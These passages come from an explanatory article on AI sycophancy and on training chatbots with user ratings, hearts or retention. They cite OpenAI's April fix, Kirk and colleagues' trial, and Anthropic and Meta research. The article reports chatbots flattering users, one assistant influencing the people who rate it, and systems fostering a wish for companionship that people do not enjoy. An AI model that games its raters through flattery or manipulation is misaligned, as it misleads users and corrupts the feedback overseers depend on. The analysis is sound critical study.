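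The promise to block releases directly addresses what went wrong in April, because it lets someone overrule users' ratings. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction is a less certain remedy. It should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, as they did in Kirk and colleagues' trial, but it also gives a chatbot more time to influence the people who rate it, as Alice's assistant did.

OpenAI also said it would let users choose among several default personalities. This is a form of prior consent that would suit people who know they want a blunt assistant. Kirk and colleagues point out that such choices can have larger effects than they seem to, since a friendlier manner increased people's wish for AI companionship. Someone who picks a friendly personality may later want an even friendlier one.

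Anthropic's training relies on more than ratings, as does AI training in general, according to Sharma and colleagues. They write that developers now often add artificial training data based on written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central part. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the companies whose models Cheng and colleagues tested had commented directly on the *Science* version of their study. Earlier research by Anthropic concluded that sycophancy is common in AI assistants, probably partly because people's judgements favour it.

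Han and colleagues at Meta say they aim to give users "utility, delight, and trust", and they treat hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. For future work, they suggest optimizing for long-term measures such as retention, engagement and trust. Training on retention would discourage needless goodbyes if these drove people away. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. If they kept returning, training on retention would reward the system as much for them as for people who were glad they had come back.
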